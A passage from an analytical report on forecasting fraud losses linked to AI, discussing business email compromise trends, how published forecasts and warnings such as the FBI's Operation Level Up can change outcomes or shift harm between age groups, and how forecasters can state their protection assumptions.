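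A rough comparison of this kind is evidence against the claim that falling AI costs are the main reason total reported losses have grown. Language models and voice cloning should make business email compromise easier, so if the claim were true, losses from this crime should not have lagged far behind the total. They grew by only about 11% between 2022 and 2025, while total reported losses grew by about 67% between 2023 and 2025 alone. AI could still have had an effect, because companies may have offset cheaper attacks with stricter payment checks.

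### Whether a published forecast changes the outcome

A forecast about fraud can turn out wrong because people act on it. The FBI has relied on this since 2024 in Operation Level Up, in which agents identify people caught in cryptocurrency investment scams, predict that they will lose more, and warn them. Many of these predictions presumably failed because the victims believed them. HSToday reports that the operation has notified more than 8,000 people and reduced losses by more than $500 million, or roughly $62,000 per person. That saving is uncertain, because nobody can observe what those people would have lost without the warning, and some would have stopped anyway.

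Forecasts for whole groups could have a similar effect, but they could also shift some of the harm to other groups. Suppose banks read a forecast that people over 60 will bear 37% of reported losses and give them extra checks, which prevent a third of those losses, but half of the prevented losses move to younger people. Using the FBI's 2025 totals, older people's losses would fall from $7.7 billion to $5.1 billion, everyone else's would rise from $13.2 billion to $14.5 billion, and the older group's share would fall to about 26%. The forecast would look badly wrong even though the original risk was real, and younger people would be worse off because banks acted on it. If none of the prevented losses moved, the older group's share would still fall, to 28%, so the share alone would not show whether the policy had harmed anyone.

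Publicity can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If a campaign warns older people about AI scams, more of them should complain and more should mention AI, even if offenders do nothing different. Publicity about fake sexual images can also alert potential offenders to the software that makes them. Musk's post about Grok seems to have had that effect, and a warning that named particular products might do the same on a smaller scale.

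Deloitte's projection of $40 billion in losses in 2027 will be difficult to judge. Biometric Update reported it alongside Deloitte's advice that banks should buy AI tools, work with outside companies and hire more staff. If losses fall short of the projection, it may have been too high, or banks may have prevented some losses by following the advice.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by saying what protection they assume. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts for two sets of estimates, one if organizations carried on as before and one if they made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks. The worked forecast above mixes the two, because its ranges for attempts and success rates allow for better protection without specifying any. A more useful version would give one range for 2028 under the bank and platform rules of 2025 and another under stronger rules. Forecasters would also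 commit in advance to a survey that measures losses in every group, including those that receive no extra protection.
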